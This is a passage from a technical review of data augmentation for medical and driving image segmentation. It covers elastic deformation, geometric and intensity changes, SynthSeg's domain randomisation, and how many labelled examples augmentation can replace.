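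A fold in the deformation makes the anatomy wrong, since a single lesion may appear three times. Laying the warped outline over the warped image won't reveal this, because the label map has gone through the same fold and every pixel still has the right class for the tissue it shows.

Capping the displacements can prevent folding. If no displacement exceeds $d$ in either direction and the nodes are $s$ apart, linear interpolation keeps the determinant at or above $1 - 4d/s$, so the warp cannot fold if $d < s/4$. *Tubule segmentation of fluorescence microscopy images based on convolutional neural networks* (2018) describes nodes 64 pixels apart that move by up to 15 pixels, just inside the limit of 16. It interpolates with B-splines, which are smoother, so the limit is only a guide there. U-Net's Gaussian displacements have no cap, so folding is never ruled out, even on large images, where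 it is unlikely.

### U-Net's results

Ronneberger and colleagues chose elastic deformation because tissue often deforms this way and the effect can be simulated efficiently. They tested U-Net on three tasks with very few labelled images. The first was to find cell membranes in electron microscope images of a fruit fly larva's nerve cord, and the other two were to outline cells in light microscope images.

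| Task | Training images | U-Net | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membranes (warping error, lower is better) | 30 | 0.000353 | 0.000355 |
| Brain tumour cells (IoU) | 35, partly annotated | 92% | 83% |
| HeLa cells (IoU) | 20, partly annotated | 77.5% | 46% |

U-Net's lead on the membranes was negligible, and the runner-up did better on a second error measure. U-Net's lead on HeLa cells was very large, but there was no unaugmented U-Net to compare against, so the results don't show how much of that lead came from deformation. U-Net also had a new architecture and a loss that put extra weight on the narrow gaps between touching cells. For the membranes, Ronneberger and colleagues also averaged the network's predictions over seven rotated copies of each test image.

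### Experiments that isolate deformation

Simard and colleagues had already made a cleaner comparison, on handwritten digits. A simple two-layer network misclassified 1.6% of the test digits without augmentation, 1.1% with affine distortions (such as shifts, rotations and slants), and 0.7% with elastic ones. For a convolutional network, switching from affine to elastic distortions cut the errors from 0.6% to 0.4%, or from about 60 to 40 of the 10,000 test digits. They had 50,000 training digits, so this is evidence that deformation can help even when labels are plentiful. However, the task was to classify the digits, not to outline them.

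Judging a warp by eye can be misleading. In their illustrations, Simard and colleagues describe $\sigma = 8$ as matching the movements of a hand and $\sigma = 4$ as too variable, yet $\sigma = 4$ gave the lowest error.

Cirillo, Abramian and Eklund (2020) provide the most direct test for outlines in *What is the best data augmentation for 3D brain tumor segmentation?* They trained a three-dimensional U-Net on MRI scans of 369 patients, adding one kind of augmentation at a time, and compared Dice scores for three tumour regions on 125 other patients. Only elastic deformation with a standard deviation of 2 voxels and random brightness adjustment significantly improved the scores for all three regions. Scaling by up to 20% improved the scores for two regions, flipping and rotation by up to 90° each improved them for one, and rotation by up to 15°, 30° or 60° improved them for none.

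With the larger deformation of 10 voxels, only one region improved, and Cirillo and colleagues judged that the brains had become too distorted. If their grid had three nodes along each side of the 128-voxel training block, 2 voxels would correspond to a stretch of about 4% and 10 voxels to about 22%.

The Dice scores appear only in plots, so the tables show which gains were statistically significant but not how large they were. The weak result for rotation may be specific to this data set, where every brain had already been aligned to the same template and the test scans were therefore not tilted. The experiment used 369 labelled patients, so it cannot settle U-Net's claim about training on very few images.

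Combining augmentations didn't improve on the best single ones. Cirillo and colleagues suspected that the network saw too few unaltered scans, because they applied each augmentation with a probability of one half. With five augmentations, this leaves only about 3% of scans unaltered.

Later medical studies mostly test deformation together with other augmentations. Toufani, Dansereau and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Preprocessing for Robust Spinal Cord Segmentation in Cervical Myelopathy*, outlined spinal cords in patients whose cords were partly compressed. They added rotation, shifts, scaling, intensity changes and elastic deformation of up to 2 voxels in a single step. The Dice score rose from 0.56 to 0.61 on severely compressed slices, but by only 0.002 on slices of normal shape.

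The gain may have come from any part of the bundle, not necessarily the elastic deformation. A deformation of 2 voxels is 0.7 mm within a slice, which is far too little to flatten a cord as compression does, and Toufani and colleagues intended it to mimic only mild variation. Their test set also had just 30 patients.

### nnU-Net's default

nnU-Net, the self-configuring program from the previous section, does not use elastic deformation by default. The list of augmentations in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* includes rotation, scaling and mirroring but not deformation, and gives no reason for the omission. A list of nnU-Net's defaults from 2025, in *Transformer-based cardiac substructure segmentation from contrast and non-contrast computed tomography*, still doesn't include it.

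The amount of computation may be part of the explanation. Idiap's deformation function creates a bottleneck in training, according to its documentation, whereas nnU-Net performs rotation and scaling together in a single lookup that takes little computation. Another possible reason is that nnU-Net's developers wanted defaults that work on any data set. When they tried changes to other parts of the program on ten data sets, few of the effects were consistent.

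Some users turn deformation on. *VIBESegmentator* used it to multiply its training images by a factor of 4 to 500. *Studying Robustness of Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift in cardiac MRI* (Full, Isensee and colleagues, 2020) applied it with probability 0.1 in the version of nnU-Net that won a competition on heart scans from several manufacturers' machines. That version also used more frequent rotation and different normalisation layers, so the win is only weak evidence that deformation helps.

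Random warps may not resemble real anatomy, so some developers instead learn deformations from unlabelled scans, as in *Semi-supervised Task-driven Data Augmentation for Medical Image Segmentation* (2020). Others base them on image registration, which calculates the warp that aligns one scan with another, as in *++nnU-Net* (2026).

### Rotation, scaling, flipping and cropping

Simpler geometric changes can have a very large effect. In the same study, Full and colleagues trained nnU-Net on heart scans of 50 patients from one manufacturer's scanners and tested it on scans of 25 patients from the same or another manufacturer's scanners. They trained it both without augmentation and with rotation of up to 30°, scaling by 0.7 to 1.4, and flips.

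| Trained on | Tested on | Dice without augmentation | Dice with rotation, scaling and flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Siemens | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Siemens | Philips | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Philips | Philips | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Philips | Siemens | 0.16 | 0.61 |

Two heavier sets of augmentations did not improve the score in the last row, reaching 0.59 and 0.57. Training on 25 patients from each manufacturer, still 50 in total, raised the Dice score on Siemens scans from 0.61 to 0.88. The same mixture without augmentation scored only 0.61, so the improvement required both mixed data and augmentation. Full and colleagues could not explain why transfer worked much better in one direction than in the other.

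Flips and quarter-turns move each pixel exactly onto another pixel. Any other rotation requires blending neighboring pixels, which blurs the image slightly. A program that rotates, then scales, then bends an image will blur it three times. It is better to combine the movements and sample the original image only once.

Rotation also leaves blank corners. Filling a square 128 pixels wide after a 30° rotation requires a source square about 175 pixels wide. nnU-Net therefore cuts out a larger patch first, transforms it and then trims it.

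The voxels in medical scans are often not cubes. In one set of heart scans, the pixels are 1.56 mm wide but the slices are 10 mm apart. Tilting such a scan out of the slice plane requires interpolating between slices, so nnU-Net rotates and scales it only within the slice. Strengths given in voxels can mislead for the same reason. In the spinal cord study, 2 voxels was 0.7 mm within a slice but would be 6.6 mm along the cord.

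Training on random rotations within a range doesn't guarantee that the model handles every angle in that range, since the random draws may seldom land on the angle it handles worst. Checking this takes a separate test.

Cropping keeps the labels of the remaining pixels correct but removes context. In one liver data set, nnU-Net's usual patch covers only about a sixtieth of a typical scan, which, according to the nnU-Net paper, makes it hard to tell the liver from the spleen. nnU-Net therefore offers a second design, in which one network outlines the organs on a coarse version of the whole scan and another refines the result. Random crops also tend to miss small structures, so nnU-Net ensures that a third of its patches contain at least one labelled structure.

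Rotation poses a further difficulty for detectors because most use upright boxes. If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 120 high, rotating it by 10° and drawing an upright box around its corners gives a box about 60 pixels wide and 125 high. The new box has over 50% more area, and much of the added area is background. If an outline of the pedestrian is available, the program should rotate the outline and fit a new box to it.

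### Boxes, cameras and lidar points

A driving system usually needs to locate objects in three dimensions. Its training labels are boxes with a position, a size, a heading and often a velocity, and its inputs may combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. One transformation therefore has to change several of these inputs and labels consistently. The rules below for lidar data assume that $x$ points forward, $y$ points left and the heading is measured from straight ahead.

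| Change | Points and box centres | Heading | Box size | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn by $\theta$ about the vertical axis | Turn by $\theta$ | Add $\theta$ | Same | Turn by $\theta$ |
| Left–right mirroring | Reverse $y$ | Reverse the sign | Same | Reverse the $y$ part |
| Scaling by $s$ | Multiply by $s$ | Same | Multiply by $s$ | Multiply by $s$ |

Even if the labels are correct, moving an object may produce a pattern of points that a real lidar couldn't record. A lidar sends out pulses at fixed angles, so the number that hit an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. If a program moves a car from 10 m to 20 m away, it should keep only about a quarter of the car's points. It also has to delete the points that the car would now hide, and it can't restore the ones that the car used to hide. Rotating the whole scene about the sensor's vertical axis avoids these problems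 because no distance changes.

Enlargement is the awkward geometric change for camera images because it makes objects look closer. A pedestrian of height $h$ at distance $Z$ appears $fh/Z$ pixels tall, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $f = 1000$, a 1.7 m pedestrian 20 m away is 85 pixels tall. Enlarging the image by 1.25 makes them 106 pixels tall, which matches either a focal length of 1250 at 20 m or the old focal length at 16 m. The augmentation program therefore has to update either the focal length or the distance label. If it updates neither, the model learns that a pedestrian who looks 16 m away is at 20 m, and a braking system that relies on this estimate would react late.

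Cropping shifts the camera's recorded optical centre, and mirroring reflects it. On a car with several cameras, mirroring the scene also requires swapping the left and right images.

Systems that combine the two sensors use a calibration to find the pixel that belongs to each lidar point. Suppose the program turns the lidar points by 5° and leaves the camera image alone. At 40 m, each point is then 3.5 m to the side of where the camera saw it, so the model may attach a pedestrian's pixels to an empty patch of road. To prevent this, the program has to undo the turn before it projects the points into the image:

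$$\text{pixel} \sim K\,T\,R^{-1}p'.$$

Here $p'$ is the turned point, $R$ the turn, $T$ the change from lidar to camera coordinates and $K$ the camera's projection.

Elastic deformation fits badly into this scheme. It bends kerbs and lane markings that should be straight, producing pictures that no ordinary camera could have taken. The program would have to treat each warp as a new lens distortion and apply it to every projected point. Even for two-dimensional outlines, *Unlocking Robust Semantic Segmentation Performance via Label-only Elastic Deformations* (2025) notes that developers seldom use elastic deformation on driving scenes, because warping adds unrealistic textures to the image. The paper proposes deforming only the labels. This deliberately breaks the match between image and outline, and aims to make the model less sensitive to small errors in hand-drawn outlines.

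## Random intensity changes and fully synthetic training images

Two scanners can record the same brain with different brightness, sharpness and noise, and bending or rotating the training scans does not prepare a model for these differences. Intensity augmentation does, by randomly changing pixel values. It moves nothing in the image, so the outlines and boxes used as labels can stay the same. Some developers go further and train only on artificial scans generated with random grey levels.

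### Seven intensity changes

In the formulas below, $x$ is a pixel's old value and $x'$ is its new one, both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes most of these intensity changes and their physical causes in MRI.

| Change | Formula | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $x' = bx$ | A camera's exposure or a scanner's signal gain |
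| Contrast | $x' = m + c(x - m)$, where $m$ is the image's mean | Settings that spread grey levels apart or squeeze them together |
| Gamma | $x' = x^{\gamma}$ | The nonlinear brightness curve of cameras and displays |
| Noise | $x' = x + n$, with a new Gaussian $n$ for each pixel | Random electrical fluctuations in the sensor |
| Blur | $x'$ is a weighted mean of $x$ and the pixels around it | Poor focus, or voxels that contain several tissues |
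| Low resolution | Shrink the image, then enlarge it again | Thick slices or coarse pixels |
| Bias field | $x' = x\,B(p)$, where $B$ varies smoothly with position $p$ | Uneven sensitivity across an MRI scanner's coils |

Gamma adjustment changes the greys in an image but leaves pure black and pure white unchanged. A pixel of 0.25 rises to about 0.38 at a gamma of 0.7 and falls to 0.125 at a gamma of 1.5. Multiplying the brightness by 1.5 would also raise that pixel to about 0.38. However, a pixel of 0.8, which rises only to 0.86 at a gamma of 0.7, would rise to 1.2 when multiplied by 1.5. Values above the maximum of 1 all become plain white, so the detail in those areas is lost.

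The bias field is a gradual change in brightness across an MRI scan, usually of 10–20%. If white matter has a value of 0.6 and grey matter 0.5, a 20% drop in signal towards the left reduces white matter there to 0.48, making it darker than grey matter on the right. A model that sorts tissues by absolute brightness will confuse the two. Training on random bias fields makes a model less likely to rely on absolute brightness.

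Hoffmann blurs the image before adding Gaussian noise, because blurring afterwards would also smooth the noise, and the noise level would then indicate how much blur the program had applied. Gaussian noise is a simplification, since noise in ordinary MRI images follows a Rician distribution. Fog and rain need other methods, because their effect on a pixel depends on how far away the object is.

### A published recipe

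Jung, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic segmentation and labeling of T1, T7, and T12 thoracic vertebrae*, trained nnU-Net to find three vertebrae on chest X-rays of newborns, which doctors use as landmarks when they check the position of a breathing tube or catheter. Alongside rotation, scaling and mirroring, they used these intensity changes:

| Change | Range | Probability per image |
|---|---|---|
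| Gamma | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Low resolution | Shrink to between 0.5 and 1 times the size | 0.25 |
| Blur | Standard deviation 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Brightness | Multiply by 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Contrast | Multiply by 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.15 |
| Noise | Variance 0 to 0.1 | 0.10 |

If the program draws each change independently, about 27% of the images keep their original intensities, and the average image gets 1.15 changes. The network reached Dice scores of 0.80 to 0.83 on X-rays from the same group of hospitals. Jung and colleagues did not train the network without augmentation, so the scores don't show how much the augmentation helped.

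Anyone copying such a list has to check whether the noise limit is a variance or a standard deviation. The limit of 0.1 here is a variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.32. *Interactive deep learning for myocardial scar segmentation using cardiovascular magnetic resonance* (Moafi, Moafi and colleagues, 2026) also gives a limit of 0.1, but as a standard deviation, so its strongest noise is about a third as strong.

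### How SynthSeg makes its training scans

The same tissue can look bright or dark on an MRI scan, depending on the scanner's settings. In adults, white matter is brighter than grey matter on a T1-weighted scan and darker on a T2-weighted one. Mild changes in gamma or contrast cannot turn one kind of scan into the other, because they keep the tissues in the same order of brightness. A network trained on T1 scans therefore tends to fail on T2 scans, even with these augmentations.

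Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, removed the order altogether. They used domain randomisation, which means training on synthetic images whose appearance varies at random, often beyond what any real sensor produces. Developers had earlier used the approach to control robot arms and to detect cars in street scenes. SynthSeg outlines brain structures, and its program makes a new training scan at every step:

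1. It picks one of 1,020 label maps, each giving the structure at every voxel of a real person's brain. Experts drew 20 of these maps by hand, and existing software produced the rest.
2. It rotates the map by up to 20° about each axis, scales it by 0.8 to 1.2, shifts it by up to 30 mm and bends it. The bending method treats random vectors as velocities and follows them in small steps, which rules out folds.
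3. For each structure $k$, it draws a mean grey level $\mu_k$ between 0 and 255 and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ between 0 and 35. It then draws every voxel of that structure from the Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$.
4. It multiplies the image by a random bias field, made by enlarging a $4 \times 4 \times 4$ grid of Gaussian numbers and taking the exponential.
5. It rescales the image to 0–1 and applies a random gamma. The logarithm of gamma has a variance of 0.4, so about a third of the values fall outside 0.53 to 1.88.
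6. It picks a slice direction, a slice spacing of 1 to 9 mm and a thickness no greater than the spacing. It blurs the image to imitate the thickness, samples it at the chosen spacing, and enlarges it back to 1 mm voxels.
7. It gives the image to a three-dimensional U-Net and scores the output against the label map from step 2.

There is no separate stage for adding noise, because $\sigma_k$ covers both scanner noise and natural variation within a tissue. Training for 300,000 steps took about seven days on one graphics processor.

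Step 3 is the main difference between SynthSeg and ordinary augmentation. The hippocampus may be bright in one image and dark in the next, so the network cannot identify it by brightness and has to rely on shape, position and neighbouring structures. In about 8% of images, two given neighbouring structures have mean grey levels within 10 of each other. Their boundary is then hard to see, and the network has to infer it from the surrounding anatomy.

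SynthSeg never trained on a real scan, but real scans still influenced its development. The label maps came from real people, and Billot and colleagues used scans of seven people to tune the ranges and choose the final network. Three of the seven belonged to a collection that also supplied two of the kinds of scan counted as unseen in the tests.

### SynthSeg on real scans

Billot and colleagues compared SynthSeg with four other methods. The most similar was a supervised network with the same architecture and similar augmentation, but trained on real T1 scans. Two others used domain adaptation, which adjusts a trained network to a new kind of scan using unlabelled examples. Test-time adaptation retunes a small part of the network on the new scans, while SIFA learns to translate images between the old and new kinds and needs retraining for each new kind. The fourth method, SAMSEG, fits a statistical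 model of the brain to each scan separately, which takes about 15 minutes, compared with about ten seconds for SynthSeg.

| Test scans (people) | Supervised on T1 | Test-time adaptation | SIFA | SAMSEG | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, from a training collection (15) | 0.91 | – | – | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| T1, seven other collections (1,000) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| T2 (15) | – | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
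| Scan for deep brain stimulation (15) | – | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Proton density (8) | – | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| FLAIR, 5 mm slices (2,393) | – | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| CT, 3 mm slices (6) | – | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The figures are mean Dice scores, and a dash marks a combination that does not apply. nnU-Net, trained on the same T1 scans, matched the supervised network in the first row and scored 0.84 in the second.

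SynthSeg scored 3 points lower on familiar scans but led on every unfamiliar contrast. Some of these leads are smaller than they look, because the reference outlines for most of these collections came from running FreeSurfer, a standard brain-imaging program, on a T1 scan of the same person. FreeSurfer's own Dice scores are about 0.85 to 0.88, so Billot and colleagues treat all results above 0.85 as equally good. By that standard, SynthSeg and the supervised network do equally well in the second row. The leads on FLAIR and CT are more convincing because the other methods score well below 0.85, although the CT result is based on six people.

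A further experiment tested whether the outlines were accurate enough to detect the shrinkage of the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease. On sharp T1 scans, hippocampal volume measured with FreeSurfer differed by 1.38 standard deviations between 50 patients and 50 healthy people. On FLAIR scans with 5 mm slices, where the hippocampus appears in only two or three slices, the difference was 1.24 with SynthSeg and 0.53 with SAMSEG.

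SynthSeg also worked on hearts. After training on label maps from 13 MRI scans, it outlined seven heart regions with Dice scores of 0.81 to 0.91 on MRI and 0.84 to 0.94 on CT.

### Failures in the hospital archive

Research scans are cleaner than hospital ones. In *Robust Segmentation of Brain MRI in the Wild with Hierarchical CNNs*, Billot, Magdamo and colleagues (2022) ran SynthSeg on more than 10,000 uncurated scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. They had reference outlines for 500 test scans and judged SynthSeg's results on these by eye. It made large errors on 82 scans, about one in six, and small errors on 103, mostly where the scan was noisy or the tissues had similar grey levels. These errors occurred even though SynthSeg had trained on a much wider range of images than the hospital produces.

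The successor, SynthSeg+, divides the work among three networks. The first sorts the brain into four broad classes: white matter, grey matter, fluid and cerebellum. The second corrects anatomically implausible results, such as a patch of cerebral grey matter inside the cerebellum. The third uses the original scan and the corrected map to outline the individual structures.

On the 82 worst scans, SynthSeg+ scored 23.5 Dice points higher than SynthSeg. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the group consists of scans on which SynthSeg had failed, and almost any other method would score higher there. But SynthSeg+ also had the best scores on the other scans. Leaving out the correcting network reduced the gain on the worst scans to 16.5 points.

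The first and third networks still learned from synthetic images only, but the correcting network learned from the mistakes that the first one made on degraded real scans. Made-up mistakes, such as random label swaps, do not accurately represent the errors a segmentation network makes. The improvement therefore did not come from more randomisation alone.

### The dispute over realism

Supporters of domain randomisation hold that training images should vary more than real ones, even if they look nothing like a real scan, so that real scans fall within the range covered in training. In Hoffmann's suggested starting ranges, for example, the bias field can remove up to 50% of the signal, compared with 10–20% in practice.

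Billot and colleagues tested this idea by making SynthSeg's training images more realistic. One version imitated the resolution of the target scans, and another imitated both their resolution and their contrast. Even though the team retrained both versions for each target, the versions scored on average 1.4 and 2.6 Dice points lower, respectively, than the fully random one. However, wider random ranges did not always help. Narrowing the mean grey levels from 0–255 to 10–240 and the standard deviations from 0–35 to 1–25 made almost no difference. Narrowing them to 50–200 and 1–15, which risked excluding grey levels found in real scans, lowered the score by 2.1 points.

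This experiment is weaker evidence against realism than it first appears, because its "realistic" versions still filled every structure with Gaussian noise around one grey level, unlike real tissue. It shows that narrowing the range of a crude simulator gives worse results. Billot and colleagues suggest that random settings help partly by making up for the simulator's wrong assumptions, and a better simulator would have fewer of those.

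Other researchers start from real scans and add effects that scanners are known to cause. In *Data Augmentation-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Llambias, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2023) used rotation, deformation, noise, bias fields and two artefacts specific to MRI, Gibbs ringing and ghosting. Gibbs ringing produces bands beside sharp edges, while ghosting occurs when movement leaves faint copies of the head in the image. They simulated both by altering the frequency data from which a scanner reconstructs its image.

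Researchers trained a network to outline the hippocampus using 15 T1 scans from one collection, OASIS, and tested it on that collection and three others. The comparison network was nnU-Net with its usual augmentation.

| Test collection | Dice with nnU-Net's augmentation | Dice with MRI-specific augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS (training source) | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Hammers | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| HarP | 0.37 | 0.75 |
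| LPBA40 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

The average improved because the worst results became much less common. About 20% of the standard network's outlines missed the hippocampus completely, and none of the new network's did. The share scoring below 0.6 fell from 43% to 5%, but the share below 0.8 fell only from 72% to 57%, so many outlines were still rough. The team had also used other HarP scans to set the strength of each effect, so HarP was not a fully independent test.

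In their ablation tests, bias fields and rotation helped most, while noise and deformation had little effect. The noise result is weak evidence, because the standard deviation of the added noise never exceeded 0.0001, a thousandth of the limit in the heart study by Moafi and colleagues. Adding Gibbs ringing slightly hurt performance, perhaps because the test scans contained none.

Llambias and colleagues, like the randomisers, favoured strong variation, and they looked for the largest changes that did no damage. The two groups disagree mainly over whether to start from real scans and whether each change should correspond to something that happens in a scanner. The hippocampus experiment covers new scanners and new groups of people but only T1 scans, while SynthSeg's clearest advantage is on new contrasts. A hospital that always uses one type of scan therefore has good reason to keep its real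 scans and augment them, whereas one that receives every type has more to gain from randomisation. Neither study compares the two approaches directly.

Hoffmann's review ranks domain-randomised methods against their rivals across many data sets and finds that they generalise well but are not always the most accurate. SynthSeg ranks at the 92nd percentile on average, 0.3 Dice points behind the best method for each data set. Some methods for aligning scans rank near the middle, up to 2.3 points behind the best. Several others have perfect ranks, but a few of those were compared with only one rival. Hoffmann helped develop some of the ranked methods, so the admission that they are not always the most accurate is more credible than the praise. The review also warns that very wide randomisation ranges can make the task too hard or waste the network's capacity, and it recommends removing differences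 by preprocessing where that is easy, for instance by rotating every head to the same orientation.

*Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI* (Hoffmann, Zöllei and Dalca, 2025) mixes the two approaches in BabySeg, a segmentation tool for children up to about five years old. Randomised contrast suits infants because the contrast between their brain tissues changes as they grow. On a newborn's T1 scan, the cortex is brighter than the white matter. At around 6 to 8 months the two are hard to tell apart, and by the first birthday the white matter is brighter. During the change, one scan can show bright cortex at the front of the brain and dark cortex at the back.

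At each training step, BabySeg's program prepares one to four images of the same brain. Some are synthetic, with a random grey level for each structure. About half the time, one or two are real scans whose grey levels the program remaps through a random smooth curve. The real scans supply details that are hard to synthesise, and the remapping keeps the network from relying on one contrast. The program then adds bias fields, blur, noise and other defects, and sometimes blanks out whole slices.

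Hoffmann and colleagues tested BabySeg on two collections of scans that were not in its training data, including scans of children up to four years older than any in that data. It was usually among the two most accurate methods, and its average Dice scores never fell well below 0.70, as both rival programs' scores did in several tests. The experiment doesn't show that mixing real and synthetic images was the reason, because BabySeg also has a new architecture that combines several scans of one child, and the team did not train a version on synthetic images alone. One of the rivals, BIBSNet, was also trained on a mixture.

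Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UNIVERS*, randomise even the arrangement of the organs, so their training images don't resemble a human body at all. Their network learns to match points between scans, and can then find the adrenal glands in other scans using one scan in which they are marked. They report that it beat existing methods on three data sets, with the largest advantage when one scan was CT and the other MRI. However, they vary the field of view and the pose in separate training examples, because large changes in both at once could make the matching too hard to learn.

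### Missing structures, disease and lost cues

A program that generates images from label maps can only include structures that the maps contain. SynthSeg needs a label for every tissue in the scan, including skin, bone and eyes, even though it outlines only the brain. When labels are missing, developers can group the unlabelled voxels by brightness and treat each group as a structure. Billot and colleagues did this for the tissue around the heart. The method works only for structures present in the original scans. If none of those patients had a metal implant or a tumour, training includes no examples of one, and the network will assign each voxel of an implant or tumour to a healthy structure or to the background.

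Ageing and Alzheimer's disease enlarge the fluid-filled ventricles far beyond what SynthSeg's random deformations produce from healthy brains. Billot and colleagues compared a version trained on the 20 hand-drawn maps with one that also used the 1,000 automatic maps, half of which came from a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. On the 30 test subjects with the largest ventricles, the extra maps raised the Dice score by 4.7 points. The team left tumours and most other lesions to future work, and Hoffmann warns that models may still perform poorly on rare diseases.

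Because the program generates each image to match its label map exactly, a boundary drawn a voxel too far out on one scan does not harm the network. Hoffmann also argues that no labelling error can, but if the maps consistently leave off the tail of the hippocampus, every synthetic hippocampus will lack a tail and the network will learn the wrong shape.

The same limit applies to artefacts. Gibbs ringing and the effects of breathing and pulsation are hard to imitate, and a network trained only on simplified versions can learn to handle those but fail on real ones. The MRI-specific effects that Llambias and colleagues simulate could be added to a randomised program without giving up its random contrasts.

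Random intensity changes do the most harm when brightness is the evidence of disease. Moafi and colleagues outlined scars left by heart attacks, which appear bright after an injection of gadolinium. Their reference outlines began with a rule that marks any voxel brighter than half the peak as scar. Even a moderate gamma change can move tissue across such a threshold, as in the earlier lesion example. SynthSeg's method would alter brightness much more. Because it assigns grey levels independently at random, the scar would be darker than healthy muscle in half the training images, and the network could no longer learn that scars are bright.

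SynthSeg avoids this problem by not outlining lesions. It pastes white-matter lesions into about half of its training maps so that lesions don't disturb its outlines of other structures. Methods that start from real scans keep the cue. On FLAIR scans, where these lesions are bright, Llambias and colleagues reached a Dice score of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the winner of a public competition.

Training with randomised intensities can still work for lesions, since their position and shape also help identify them. Hoffmann's comparison includes one such method, which outperformed the one or two methods it was compared with. A developer could also make brightness informative again by always making lesions brighter than their surroundings. The network would then rely on that difference, and would probably do worse on any type of scan where the same lesions appear dark.

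## How many labelled examples augmentation can replace

Ronneberger and colleagues trained U-Net on as few as 20 partly labelled images, and SynthSeg was trained without any real scans, but neither experiment measured how much labelling the augmentation saved. A hospital that pays radiologists to draw outlines needs to know this. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) developed a way to measure it and tested it on small photographs. They calculate an exchange rate, which is the number of extra real examples that would improve a model as much as the augmentation does.

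### Calculating an exchange rate

The method starts by training the same network without augmentation on larger and larger data sets. A curve fitted to the results gives accuracy as a function of the number of examples $n$:

$$f_{\text{ref}}(n) = a\,n^{-c} + b .$$

Here $b$ is the accuracy that the curve approaches as $n$ grows, $a$ is negative, and $c$ controls how quickly the gap closes. A second curve, $f_{\text{aug}}$, describes the same network trained with augmentation. The value of the augmentation at $n$ examples is then

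$$f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(n)\big) - n .$$

The inverse function $f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into the number of unaugmented examples needed to reach it.

Suppose that error without augmentation is $2n^{-0.25}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples. At 10,000 examples the error is 0.20, and augmentation lowers it to 0.16. Reaching 0.16 without augmentation would take $(2/0.16)^4 \approx 24{,}400$ examples, so augmentation replaces about 14,400 labelled examples.

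The same improvement can replace a very different number of labelled examples on another task. If the error were $20n^{-0.5}$, it would also be 0.20 at 10,000 examples, but reaching 0.16 would take only about 5,600 more. A given improvement from augmentation replaces the most examples on tasks where error falls slowly as data is added.

### Exchange rates for small photographs

Geiping and colleagues used CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 193,523 training images left after they removed duplicates. Their main network was a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, which they trained for the same number of steps at every data set size.

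The strongest augmentation plotted combined random flips and crops with TrivialAug, which applies one of 14 colour or geometric changes at random. At 50,000 images, it was worth about 100,000 extra images, but its benefit shrank fastest as the data set grew. Left–right flips alone were worth much less on small data sets but kept helping up to about 350,000 images. The 350,000 figure is extrapolated well beyond the number of images available.

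Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to how diverse and how realistic the augmented images are. TrivialAug produces diverse images, which a network with little data needs, but many of them look unlike real photographs and become a hindrance once there are enough real images. Mirrored photographs look real but add only one new version of each image.

They separated the two properties by replacing every image with a fixed number of altered copies. When one TrivialAug copy, also flipped and cropped at random, replaced each original, 48,000 images were worth only 0.70 times as many unaltered ones. Four copies of each were worth 1.98 times as many, and 16 copies were worth 3.71 times as many.

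The value of an augmentation also depends on the test images. The next table gives the number of unaugmented images needed to match 48,000 augmented ones, divided by 48,000. A value below 1 means the augmentation did harm. CIFAR-10 is a similar collection that its makers processed slightly differently. The last column uses CIFAR-10 images degraded by effects such as noise and blur.

| Augmentation | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | Degraded CIFAR-10 |
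|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Upside-down flips | 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Random crops | 2.59 | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | No amount is enough |
| TrivialAug with flips and crops | 4.0 | 7.6 | No amount is enough |

The largest unaugmented training set had 192,000 images, so values of 4 or more are extrapolations. Even the result for TrivialAug on CINIC-10 is rough, because a value of 4.0 means 144,000 extra images, but the fitted curves gave about 100,000 at nearly the same size.

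"No amount is enough" means that the curve for unaugmented training levels off below the accuracy that augmentation reached, so the inverse function has no value at that accuracy. Adding sharp photographs doesn't train a network to recognise blurred ones. However, some of the augmentations, most obviously blur, resemble the test degradations, so this result doesn't show that strong augmentation prepares a network for degradations it has never seen.

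Flips and crops improved accuracy on ordinary photographs but lowered it on degraded ones. A developer who chose augmentations using only clean test images would have kept both, making the model somewhat less accurate in bad conditions.

Flips were far more harmful on handwritten letters, where mirroring turns a "b" into something like a "d". With random left–right flips, 48,000 letters were only as useful as about 7,700 unflipped ones. The exchange rate between augmentation and labels therefore also measures how many labels a wrong augmentation prior wastes.

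Wider networks gained more from augmentation. Among networks of similar size, a Swin transformer, which has many features designed for images, gained little, while the more general ConvMixer gained a lot. Using other curve shapes and training lengths changed the numbers but not the overall pattern.

### Comparison with flip-invariant networks

If augmentation helped only by teaching invariance, a network with the invariance built in should do just as well without it. Geiping and colleagues tested this for left–right flips with three designs:

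- One averages the network's predictions for an image and its mirror image.
- One applies a fixed rule to choose either the image or its mirror image, so that both always lead to the same input.
- One constrains the filters inside the network so that flipping the input cannot change the answer.

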